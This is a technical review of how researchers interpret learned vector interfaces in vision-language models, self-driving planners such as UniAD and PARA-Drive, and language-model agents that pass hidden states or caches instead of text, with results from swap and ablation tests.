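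If the only possible words were "plate", "the" and "dog", with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the softmax would give "plate" a probability of 0.71. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA in which image patches of a plate produced nothing informative in the early layers, but produced "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

LatentLens, a method from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), compares the patch with words in context. They ran about three million descriptions of picture regions through the language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at eight layers. By a middle layer, the vector for "plate" in "a white plate on a table" includes information from the words before it, and might be (5, 12). Its similarity to the patch would then be 63 ÷ 65, or 0.97, so LatentLens would match the patch to "plate" and return the whole phrase.

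Real matches are much looser. In one model that Krojer and colleagues examined, the nearest word embeddings had similarities of roughly 0.07 to 0.15. Matches in context were closer, but at a middle layer their similarities still clustered between about 0.15 and 0.4 in several models. Each method returns the nearest entry however far away it is, as did the method Andreas and colleagues used to translate networks' messages.

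### How many patches make sense

Krojer and colleagues applied all three methods to 15 vision-language models. They had trained nine of these themselves, keeping both large networks frozen. They showed GPT-5 a picture with one patch marked, along with the five best matches for that patch. A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged at least one match to be related to it.

On average, 68 percent of patches were interpretable with words in context, 32 percent with the nearest word embedding and 24 percent with the logit lens. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' in 84 percent of 1,020 cases. The criterion was lenient, because a word could match by naming something elsewhere in the picture or a loosely related idea. About 12 percent of patches passed after 100 of 12,000 training steps, which roughly indicates how many pass by chance.

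Most patches were interpretable in all nine models trained for the study, but not in all six existing models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33 to 35 percent interpretable patches, while Molmo-7B-D reached 86 percent. The two low averages contradict the claim in the paper's summary that most patches are interpretable in all the models.

Neo and colleagues applied a stricter test to the logit lens. They used pictures in which people had outlined and named the objects, and counted a patch only if its best match was the object's name. In LLaVA 1.5, an average of 23.7 percent of an object's patches passed at the best layer for each picture, compared with 6.5 percent in Qwen2-VL-2B. Many of the remaining patches may have been interpretable in a looser sense. For example, some patches on a patterned sweater gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond".

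The two groups disagree about the connector's direct output. Neo and colleagues, citing earlier work, say it has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues assumed the same until they tested it. In their models built on the language model OLMo, 34 to 62 percent of patches had an interpretable nearest word embedding from the input onwards, compared with fewer than 20 percent in those built on Qwen2.

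LatentLens suggests why the embedding matrix is often a poor reference for interpreting image patch vectors. Patch vectors entering the language model tended to resemble word vectors from its middle layers, such as the eighth or sixteenth, more than those from its first. The connector seems to produce vectors like those of words the model has already partly processed.

The logit lens has a different weakness, because it reads patches through the output layer, which predicts the next token. For one patch in a picture of printed text, LatentLens gave the printed word "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", which could plausibly come next but wasn't what the patch showed. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), late-layer patches decoded to commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, the patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".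 A patch that looks meaningless under one method can therefore contain information that another method would find.

### Removing and replacing patches

These percentages don't measure whether the language model uses what the matches name. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied this. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable patches, but some models behaved strangely and the results were too preliminary to publish. The results for their models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, are another reason for caution. These models' patches were about as interpretable as the others', but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the models with other encoders.

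Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA 1.5 relies on an object's patches. They replaced patch vectors with an average vector from other pictures and counted how many objects the model no longer identified.

| Patches replaced | Lost in descriptions (%) | Lost in yes/no answers (%) | Lost in open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent patches (33 on average) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| 40 chosen by integrated gradients | 49 | 36 | 50 |
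| 40 chosen at random | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The information about an object is therefore mostly in and around the patches that show it. Neo and colleagues also stopped the last position in the text, where the answer begins, from drawing on these patches. This lowered performance by 18 percent when done in layers 15 to 24 and by 33 percent when done in every layer, so much of the information must also reach the answer through other positions.

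Replacing a patch removes everything in it, including whatever the logit lens doesn't show. One small test came closer to checking whether a particular logit lens reading matched what the patches stored. In a picture of apples, the logit lens gave numbers for background patches, as if they stored the count. When Neo and colleagues replaced those patches, the description didn't change and the numbers still appeared. They suspect that the language model's own processing produces the numbers.

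Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, changed what the patches represent instead of deleting them. They first calculated a direction for each word in a language model:

v = Jᵀu,

where u is the word's vector in the output layer, and J contains the average derivatives of the model's final vectors with respect to an earlier one. Moving the earlier vector along v raises the score of that word the most. They calculated similar directions for the patch vectors in Qwen3-VL-2B, just before its connector. Using 1,446 words, they then fitted a rotation from one set of directions to the other.

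In one test, researchers used a picture that showed the same dog twice, side by side. They took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to the image patches in one half of the picture. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92 percent of tests. It almost never did so without the added direction, or when the rotation came from shuffled words. Three of the four language models had been trained only on text.

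Answers to questions about the object's attributes also shifted to suit the new object 74 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without the change. But when Murphy and Brostow added the same difference to unrelated photographs, the model still named the new object 38 percent of the time, so the added vector can partly override what is in the picture. The experiment shows that these word directions have the expected effect on the receiver. No one has yet tested whether a patch that LatentLens matches to "clocks" makes the model write about clocks.

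### Do separate networks converge?

A single matrix or rotation can work only if the two networks arrange items similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. It reports that as vision and language models grow, the two kinds of model become more similar in which items they represent as alike.

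One test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to its caption. If three items are on both lists, the score is 0.3. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with one model of each kind and got an average of 0.135, where chance would give about 0.01. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008.

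With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. With millions, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew. The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

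Other critics question the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected similarity scores for the networks' width and depth, and most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, though agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues suspect that this remaining agreement is coarse too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity scale), so a shared design can produce similarity without learning.

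By contrast, the word directions that Murphy and Brostow compared had a similarity of 0.78 across families of language models, but only 0.57 when the researchers randomised the layers and kept the trained output vectors. Rotated directions from language models also raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold in image classifiers that had not been trained on text. This effect was only 23 percent as large, in log-odds, as that of the classifier's own directions, and two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. Here too, the networks seem to share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

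The usual training losses allow any invertible linear map, so the fact that a rotation works needs some explanation. These networks rescale each vector to a standard length before using it. After this step, a later layer can undo a rotation but not a stretch, so the angles between vectors within each network are fixed. The angles could still differ from one network to another, and Murphy and Brostow leave open why they match.

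Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove convergence for networks that learn by predicting one view of something from another. Their theorem assumes that views are paired the same way in training on different kinds of data, and that pictures and text each preserve everything about the world. They acknowledge that real data don't. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) appeared soon after in reply.

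### Language as an anchor

The frozen planner in the driving example could work with infinitely many codes because it computed only −2·speed + distance. A frozen language model has to produce a whole caption, word by word, for every training image. Far fewer codes let it do that, and those codes must work with weights trained on human text. This is a reason to expect a language model to keep the code tied to human concepts.

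The anchor doesn't determine the code exactly. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same connector from a different random starting point, an average of only 2.5 of the five best-matching tokens for a patch stayed the same, though the new matches had similar meanings.

| Training | Interpretable patches, change from 72.3% |
|---|---|
| Connector reduced to one matrix | −0.2 points |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 points |
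| Language model trained too | +5.5 points |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model frozen | −34.2 points |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model trained too | −30.2 points |

Training the language model made slightly more patches interpretable, even though it could have let the code drift, but the task had a far larger effect. In the last two rows, the model only had to say whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, and the few patches that were still interpretable matched generic words such as "upper" and "background". Choosing between two answers requires very little information from each patch, so the frozen language model constrained the code about as weakly as the planner did.

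Joint training also changes the word vectors used to interpret image patches, so for Qwen2-VL, Krojer and colleagues had to compute them with its own further trained language model instead of the original. On average, between 55 and 62 percent of its patches were still interpretable after both large networks had been trained. But neither Krojer's team nor Merullo and colleagues tried a language model that started from random weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the interpretability comes from pretraining on human language and how much from training to write captions.

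## Learned features between perception and planning in self-driving cars and robots

Researchers could compare image vectors with a language model's vocabulary, but the planner in a self-driving car outputs a path instead of words, so it offers no such reference. Engineers often add decoders, small networks that turn the vectors into boxes and lanes on a screen. Even if a decoder draws an accurate box around a stopped car, the self-driving car may have braked for another reason, though someone who sees the box and then feels the brakes will probably assume that what it shows caused the braking.

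### One braking decision in three designs

Suppose a self-driving car is moving at 10 metres per second, and glare partly hides a stopped car 20 metres ahead. The perception network outputs a probability of 0.4 that a car is there.

In a pipeline that passes boxes from perception to planning, engineers set a confidence threshold for detections. Suppose the detector reports a stationary car 20 metres ahead with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5, the planner receives an empty lane and drives on. If it is 0.3, the planner receives the same box as it would for a certain detection, and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops the vehicle after 10 metres. In both cases, an engineer can read the list of boxes afterwards and work out which module was at fault. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* counts this as a major advantage of such pipelines, but notes that the uncertainty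 of a detection is often lost on the way to the planner.

With a learned interface, the perception network passes the planner vectors that can preserve weak evidence of an object, so the planner can slow down before the detection is certain. But the engineer's only record of what the planner received is thousands of unlabelled numbers.

A hybrid design sends the same vectors to the planner and to a decoder. If z is the vectors, g the planner and d the decoder, then

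path = g(z)
boxes = d(z).

The boxes don't appear in the first equation, so removing the decoder wouldn't change how the car brakes. The boxes and the braking both depend on z, but the planner may use a different part of z than the decoder does.

### What boxes leave out

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* gives the example of a network that could infer a hidden car at night from its headlights reflecting off other objects. A list of object positions cannot record that clue. Training a detector to find every object equally well also wastes effort, because nearby moving objects matter most. Hu and colleagues add that errors in detected boxes carry over to a planner that uses them, whereas the queries in UniAD draw on a wider area of the scene, which reduces the effect of a mistake.

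In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) tested the benefit of learned features by changing the inputs to UniAD's planner. They first removed the bird's-eye-view features, a grid of learned vectors laid out like a map seen from above. They then gave the planner one kind of information at a time, either as a finished output, such as boxes, or as the learned queries behind that output. The figures are the percentages of planned paths that would have hit something in recorded drives.

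| Information given to the planner | Finished output (%) | Learned queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Road map | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Occupied areas | 1.85 | 0.38 |

When the planner received only a navigation command, the collision rate was 5.88 percent. With queries, the rate was between a fifth and a seventh of the rate with finished outputs. This comparison puts boxes at somewhat of a disadvantage, since an ordinary pipeline would supply boxes and lanes together. The advantage of queries also disappeared when the planner could read the bird's-eye-view grid. The collision rate was then 0.12 percent with the finished map added, 0.20 percent with map queries added, and 0.13 percent with neither. Access to unfiltered features seems to be what helped the planner, whether they came through the queries or the grid.

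### UniAD and its successors

UniAD's planner receives a query that stands for the car itself. Earlier modules have combined this query with those for other vehicles and for lanes. The planner adds a learned vector for "left", "right" or "forward", uses the bird's-eye-view grid and outputs a path. In 2023, the planned positions were on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier system, ST-P3. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ST-P3's code used partly incorrect human paths, so that gap is unreliable.

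Guan and colleagues call UniAD a conceptual turning point, but newer systems have outperformed it. VAD is faster because it replaced UniAD's dense maps with lines and points. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) dropped the hand-drawn three-dimensional labels and reported a collision rate of 0.43 percent three seconds ahead, against 0.71 percent for UniAD. *DriveTransformer* (2025) processes the queries for all tasks in parallel. Other recent planners, such as DiffusionDrive, start from a rough path and refine it by removing noise, according to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). *UniTeD* (2026) uses the same process to produce the perception results and the path together. It scored 90.2 on a composite driving measure, compared with 89.4 for a system that handles them separately.

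*UniTeD* lists a driving score of 45.8 for UniAD on Bench2Drive, a simulator test. *ETA* (2025) reached 69.53 by combining a large, slow model with a small, fast one. These scores measure driving, so they don't show whether the newer interfaces are easier to understand.

### Boxes that the planner never receives

Weng and colleagues' PARA-Drive separates the display from the driving. Its planner reads the bird's-eye-view grid, along with a navigation command and optional data about the car's own motion. The modules for objects, maps and occupied areas read the same grid in parallel. Engineers can switch these modules off on the road, which helps make the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, and switch them on for a display or a safety check. Weng and colleagues therefore say that the speed doesn't compromise interpretability. The display can show what the grid contains, but the boxes in it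 can't have caused the path, because switching the modules off leaves the path unchanged.

The display modules still affect the planner during training, because their errors help shape the grid. Without the module for occupied areas, the collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 percent and the share of paths leaving the road rose from 0.32 to 4.19 percent. Without the mapping module, the share of paths leaving the correct lane rose from 1.20 to 3.03 percent. The planner therefore plausibly uses much of the information that the boxes show. But an engineer who wants to know why the car braked at a particular moment still has to alter the grid and see how the planned path changes.

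Hu and colleagues describe cases in which UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its tracker had missed an object or got its direction wrong. They present this as a strength because later modules can recover from earlier mistakes. It also means the car can brake for something that never appears on the screen.

One readable output does change UniAD's path. After the planner has finished, an optimizer adjusts the path to minimize

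λ₁ × (distance from the original path)² + λ₂ × (penalties for nearby occupied cells),

where the occupied cells come from a decoded map and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. If a cell on the path changes from free to occupied, the path moves. In tests by Hu and colleagues, this step lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39 to 1.05 percent. But the formula has no term for the edge of the road, and Li and colleagues found that the step raised the share of paths crossing a kerb from 1.72 to 7.83 percent. Using a more precise collision test, Weng and colleagues got fewer collisions without it (0.16 against 0.40 percent). A person can follow exactly how this map affects the path, although the effect isn't always an improvement.

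### Blank cameras and a false speed

Many planners also receive the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate, which engineers call ego status. On a straight road at a steady speed, a planner can estimate roughly where the car should be in three seconds by multiplying its speed by three, without using the cameras. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9 percent of nuScenes, the recorded driving data on which researchers compared UniAD and VAD.

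Li and colleagues trained a small network on ego status and the navigation command alone. Its paths were 0.35 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD with cameras and ego status, and 0.46 metres for a version of UniAD whose planner received ego status. The researchers then gave a trained VAD altered images or a false speed.

| Input to VAD | Object detection score | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb crossings (%) |
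|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Images with added rain | 29.1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 |
| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing correctly, but its planned paths were on average only slightly further from the human driver's than before. With a false speed, its detections were as good as before, but its paths were badly wrong. An engineer who checked only the detected boxes would therefore have approved the runs with the false speed and rejected those with blank images.

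Any planner should change its path somewhat when the car's speed changes. But setting the speed to zero produced about twice the error of halving it, as would happen if the planner mostly extended the car's current motion. Blank images raised collisions by more than half and kerb crossings by half, so the cameras did matter on some frames.

Ego status also seems to change what the perception network learns in joint training. Li and colleagues built a simple planner trained only to match human driving paths. Its bird's-eye-view features were most active ahead of the car without ego status, but close to the car and often behind it with ego status. Li and colleagues suspect that the network no longer needed to extract much from the images. If so, even a perfect decoder would find little about the road ahead in these features, because the perception network was no longer encoding it.

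Perception matters more in turns than on straight roads. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a planner without ego status, collisions fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 percent on straight roads. Weng and colleagues tested 686 frames in which the car turned or changed lanes. A network given only the car's own motion collided in 0.94 percent of them, while PARA-Drive, which did not have that information, collided in 0.14 percent. On the full data set, the two rates were 0.20 and 0.17 percent. An average over recorded drives can therefore hide whether a planner relies on perception.

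### Hitting a car that the system has detected

A bad plan has no consequences in a recorded drive, because the camera images follow the route the human driver took. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested UniAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images as the car moves. In one scenario, UniAD's perception detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its planner kept driving and hit the car after four seconds.

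Look then froze the perception modules and tried sixteen textbook planners in place of UniAD's. These planners follow hand-written rules and read only UniAD's decoded outputs, the navigation command and the car's own motion. The best of them treated the detected car as an obstacle and passed it on the left. Over 436 scenarios, it scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. When a stationary car blocked the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered straight at the vehicle.

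Seven of the sixteen textbook planners scored lower than UniAD's, so using decoded boxes doesn't guarantee better driving. Look tuned all sixteen on other data, so the best one is less likely to have won just because it suited these scenarios, and the second-best scored almost as well, at 41.0. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those. Look attributes these 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. The two planners used the same perception network, but they drove differently and soon saw different images, so a few of the detections may have differed too.

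Look's results don't necessarily contradict those of Weng and colleagues, whose planner had far fewer collisions with queries than with boxes. Weng and colleagues trained a neural planner on each format and judged it on recorded drives, while Look changed the planner and let it act. The queries may well contain more information than the boxes, but a planner trained to imitate human drivers may not have learned to use that information to avoid a collision, because human drivers rarely head for a parked car.

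In the crash, the screen showed the box in the right place, but the car still drove into it. This is the reverse of braking for an object that the screen doesn't show. The planner may have ignored the vectors the box was decoded from, or it may have responded to them too weakly. Look replaced the planner and left the interface unchanged. Measuring how strongly UniAD's own planner depends on the detected car would require removing that car from the vectors and checking whether the path changes.

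### What Waymo says about its cars

Waymo published an outline of its architecture in December 2025. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described the outline as an attempt to build trust after Waymo's cars had killed pets. The architecture combines learned vectors, which Waymo calls embeddings, with readable objects. Waymo claims that this mix has significant benefits over purely end-to-end or purely modular designs, and that training can send error signals through the entire system.

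Understanding AI explains that Waymo's system combines a fast encoder for sensor data with a slower vision-language model based on Google's Gemini. Slides by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, show both feeding a "world decoder", which outputs driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. The slides list objects, sensor embeddings, embeddings from the vision-language model and written rationales among the system's signals.

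If the decoder reads the objects, as the diagram suggests, they could affect the driving directly, unlike the boxes in PARA-Drive. But the decoder can also get the same information from the embeddings, and a diagram can't show how much it relies on each. These are the company's own accounts, and they report no interventions that would measure this. Interventions are also needed to test the written rationales.

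### A decision vector in a small robot

Dividing the work between a slow network and a fast one creates another interface, between deciding what to do and controlling the wheels. In DriveVLM, which *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes, a slow vision-language model makes a high-level plan and a fast network handles real-time control. Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable Sensorimotor Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, built a much smaller system, MoNet, in which the vector between planning and control is easier to study. It drives a model car through corridors and has three modules:

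z = perception(camera image and route map)
h = planning(z)
steering and throttle = control(z, h).

The vector h is the robot's decision, and nobody labels it during training. The system learns to imitate human steering and throttle, with an extra loss that compares pairs of moments. If the two perception vectors are similar, this loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two decision vectors. If they aren't, the loss is the cosine similarity of the decision vectors, or zero if that is negative. For two views of the same left turn, the loss is 0 if the decision vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For a left turn and a straight corridor, the loss is 1 if the decision vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

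This sorts the decisions into groups but doesn't name them. After training, Seong and Shim label sample vectors with tasks such as "straight", "left turn" and "collision avoidance", then fit a linear classifier that gives a probability for each task. The classifier is a probe, so adding it doesn't affect the driving. It can decode the task from h, but h itself is no easier for a person to read than before.

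The control module could also bypass the decision vector h. It receives z as well, so it could steer left based on the camera image regardless of what h contains. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a left turn and the robot turns left, the classifier was right, but h may not have caused the turn. A swap test could check this by keeping z from the left turn and replacing h with the vector from a straight corridor. If the robot still turned left, the control module would be using z to choose the turn.

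## Language model agents that exchange vectors instead of text

Language model agents usually write to each other in English. One agent might plan a solution, another criticise it and a third write the answer, and an engineer can read every message afterwards. But writing is slow, because the sender has to run once for every token and the receiver then has to process those tokens again. Some researchers therefore have agents pass vectors from inside the model instead. Liu (2026) calls this latent communication in *Beyond Tokens*. Unlike the decision vector in MoNet, these vectors replace messages that people could read.

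### What one model can pass to another

Liu distinguishes three main kinds of vector. An embedding is a token's entry in the embedding matrix. A sender can also convey its uncertainty about the next token by blending the embeddings of several possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A hidden state is a token's vector after one or more of the model's layers have updated it. A key-value cache contains a key vector and a value vector for every token at every layer. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the stored keys to calculate how much of each stored value to use. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can therefore continue as if it had read the sender's text.

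The receiver can use these vectors only if they are in a format it can process. Engineers often train a small network, called an adapter, to convert them, similar to the connector between an image encoder and a language model. In the car, an adapter could turn the mixed code back into speed and distance without changing the two large networks.

How much the code can vary depends on what engineers train. The two models can adapt to each other only if they are trained jointly. If engineers freeze the models and train only an adapter, the models keep their own formats. But if the adapter has an encoder on the sender's side and a decoder on the receiver's, the short message between those two can still take many forms. Methods without training usually run copies of one model, so the vectors already have the right format. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, for example, describes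 pausing one copy mid-computation, merging in a vector from another copy and resuming.

### Interlat

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system in which a sender plans and a receiver acts. Du and colleagues tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the receiver has at most 20 steps to finish a task. The sender writes a plan, and the system stores the last-layer hidden state for each token. An adapter converts these hidden states for the receiver, which never gets the words. Du and colleagues trained the adapter and the receiver but left the sender unchanged.

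The receiver also sees the task, so it could learn to ignore the message. To prevent this, the training loss rewards it for making different predictions when the vectors come from another task. The receiver could earn this reward by making odd predictions, so another term keeps its predictions close to those that the written plan would produce. Removing the reward for different predictions lowered success on familiar tasks from 70.5 to 58.8 percent.

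| Message to the receiver | Success on familiar tasks (%) | Success on new tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the same task | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Written plan | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| None | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Vectors for another task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Eight compressed vectors | 66.4 | 60.5 |

Vectors for another task helped the receiver no more than no message did, so the content matters, although training had explicitly rewarded the receiver for distinguishing the right task's vectors from the wrong task's. The result was less clear with a much smaller receiver, which scored 61.2 percent on familiar tasks with the real vectors, 59.1 percent with vectors scrambled by a random rotation, and 50.5 percent with no vectors. Some of the smaller receiver's improvement seems to come from getting any vectors at all.

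The full-length version saves little time because the sender still has to write its plan, which takes 9.19 seconds but leaves a record people can read. The 24-fold speed-up in Du and colleagues' summary comes from shortening an untrained sender's message to eight vectors, which took 0.39 seconds and lowered success to 64.0 and 57.5 percent. To save time, they also trained a sender that feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input without choosing a word. This sender took 0.20 seconds and did better than the untrained one, as the last row of the table shows. On new tasks, its messages gave slightly lower success than no message, but the difference is within the margin of error.

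These stages train one side at a time. Du and colleagues also describe a three-agent version that can be trained jointly, because each sender passes on 32 vectors and no text. Two senders working in parallel achieved 62.9 percent success on familiar tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for one sender. A private code is most likely in this version because all three agents can adapt to one another. The main evidence about what Interlat's vectors contain is a plot in which vectors from similar tasks lie close together, an analysis Du and colleagues call preliminary. The plot suggests that a tool could decode the kind of task from the vectors, but it is not evidence that a person could follow the plan.

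### LatentMAS

LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, requires no training. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver produces text. Each of the other three feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically 40 to 80 times, then passes its key-value cache to the next agent. A fixed matrix converts each hidden state to the format of an input before it goes back in. The researchers calculate this matrix from the model's existing weights so that it maps each word's vector in the output layer approximately to that word's vector in the embedding matrix.

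Zou and colleagues report that, across nine tests, LatentMAS improved accuracy by an average of 14.6 percent over a single model, but by only 2.8 percent over the same four agents exchanging text. It ran four times as fast as the text version and produced 70.8 percent fewer tokens. When specialist agents reported to a summarizer instead, LatentMAS was 4.6 percent more accurate than the text version and 4.3 times as fast. It isn't always faster than a single model. Using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, LatentMAS took 543 seconds on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, while agents exchanging text took 1,739 seconds and a single model took 449 seconds.

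The agents aren't trained together, so they can't develop a new code for communicating. The cache is in the model's own internal format, so it is no more readable than any other internal vector, but researchers can study it with the same tools.

### Fifteen bits and forty thousand

Arguments for passing vectors often start with capacity. Du and colleagues cite figures of about 15 bits for a token and 40,000 bits for a hidden state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,768 can convey at most log₂(32,768) = 15 bits, while a vector of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. Liu makes the same comparison with vectors of at least 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, which would come to at least 131,072 bits, and describes the figure as raw capacity.

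These numbers measure storage space. A receiver that has to learn which of ten drawers to open needs 3.3 bits, however large the vector is. They also compare one vector with one token, while a message of 200 tokens can convey up to 3,000 bits. Zou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that hidden states could be 377 times as efficient as text in Qwen3-8B, but their system was about four times as fast across their tests. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* studied another four-agent system and found that the vast majority of the space was effectively unused.

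### The presence effect and the content effect

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, ran swap tests on models that start from a blank answer and revise all of it several times. An encoder compresses the sender's hidden state into four vectors of 128 numbers. A decoder converts them for the receiver, which has its own text and its own draft. The researchers define two effects:

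presence effect = accuracy with the matched message − accuracy with no message
content effect = accuracy with the matched message − accuracy with a message from another example.

The paper's most realistic test uses 1,000 science questions, each with eight possible answers. Each question draws on two facts, and each agent gets one of them along with four irrelevant statements. In a simpler test, one agent knows which of ten slots is wanted, and the other has a table with a code for each slot. The first agent has to request the code for that slot, receive it and report it.

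| Test with Dream-7B | No message (%) | Matched message (%) | Swapped message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split science questions | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| Code table | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The receiver answers 80.8 percent of the science questions correctly with the right message, 72.6 percent with no message and 46.8 percent with a swapped message. The presence effect is 8.2 points and the content effect is 34.0. The content effect is larger because a swapped message lowers accuracy by 25.8 points compared with no message. The content effect therefore shows how strongly the receiver depends on getting the right message, but not how much communication helps.

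The training probably explains why a wrong message does so much harm. Gazzaev and colleagues froze Dream-7B and trained only the encoder and decoder. For the science questions, they trained the encoder with a classifier that had to recover the correct answer option from the four vectors. The message may therefore carry something closer to "option C" than to the sender's fact. If the swapped message came from a question whose answer was F, it would push the receiver towards F. The researchers say they taught the agents this channel with labelled examples and that the agents did not invent it.

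The receiver's question, its own fact and its starting state were the same in every condition. Only the vectors changed, so they must have caused the difference in accuracy. This conclusion neither requires nor reveals the meaning of any of the 512 numbers. A more specific swap came closer to showing what the vectors mean. When the researchers changed one code in the second agent's table, the first agent reported the changed code in every case, so the vectors must have carried it. But the researchers knew which fact to look for because they had changed it themselves.

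Accuracy also depended on when the agents exchanged messages. The science agents exchanged messages four times in the main comparison, but a single exchange just before the answer raised accuracy to 87.8 percent. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early messages from unfinished drafts interfered with each agent's own work. On the code table, accuracy with a single late message was only 10.8 percent, because the second agent couldn't look up a code before it had received the request.

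### Two audits of LatentMAS

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied similar swaps to LatentMAS in July 2026. They split the presence effect into two parts:

presence effect = (accuracy with a swapped message − accuracy with no message) + content effect.

The part in brackets is what a receiver gains from a message about a different problem. The results are in percentage points, for GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

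| Test and model | Presence effect | Gain from a swapped message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the first row, the two parts nearly cancel, so communication appears to have almost no effect. In the last row, a message about another problem would have produced most of the improvement. Such a message still contains the sender's instructions and perhaps the general form of a solution, which may explain why it helps. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, and the content effect in the last row is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

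Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver produced itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the smaller model, the receiver scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the margin of error includes zero. Even when a message's content helps, the receiver may not need a second agent to produce it.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath reported a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026), with 500 problems in each of five runs. The content effect was within 2.8 points of zero for three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and a set of science questions, and for one size on medical questions. The audit used this limit because Zou and colleagues had reported an advantage over text of that size. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the effect was 1.5 points, below the 5.2 that Zhang and Emu had measured on fewer problems.

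With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.7 percent whether the cache came from the same problem or another one. Zou and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 81.1 percent with a single model to 93.8 percent with LatentMAS. The two teams used different problems, but the comparison suggests that little of this improvement came from information about the problem passed between the agents. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while swapping it for one from another question lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

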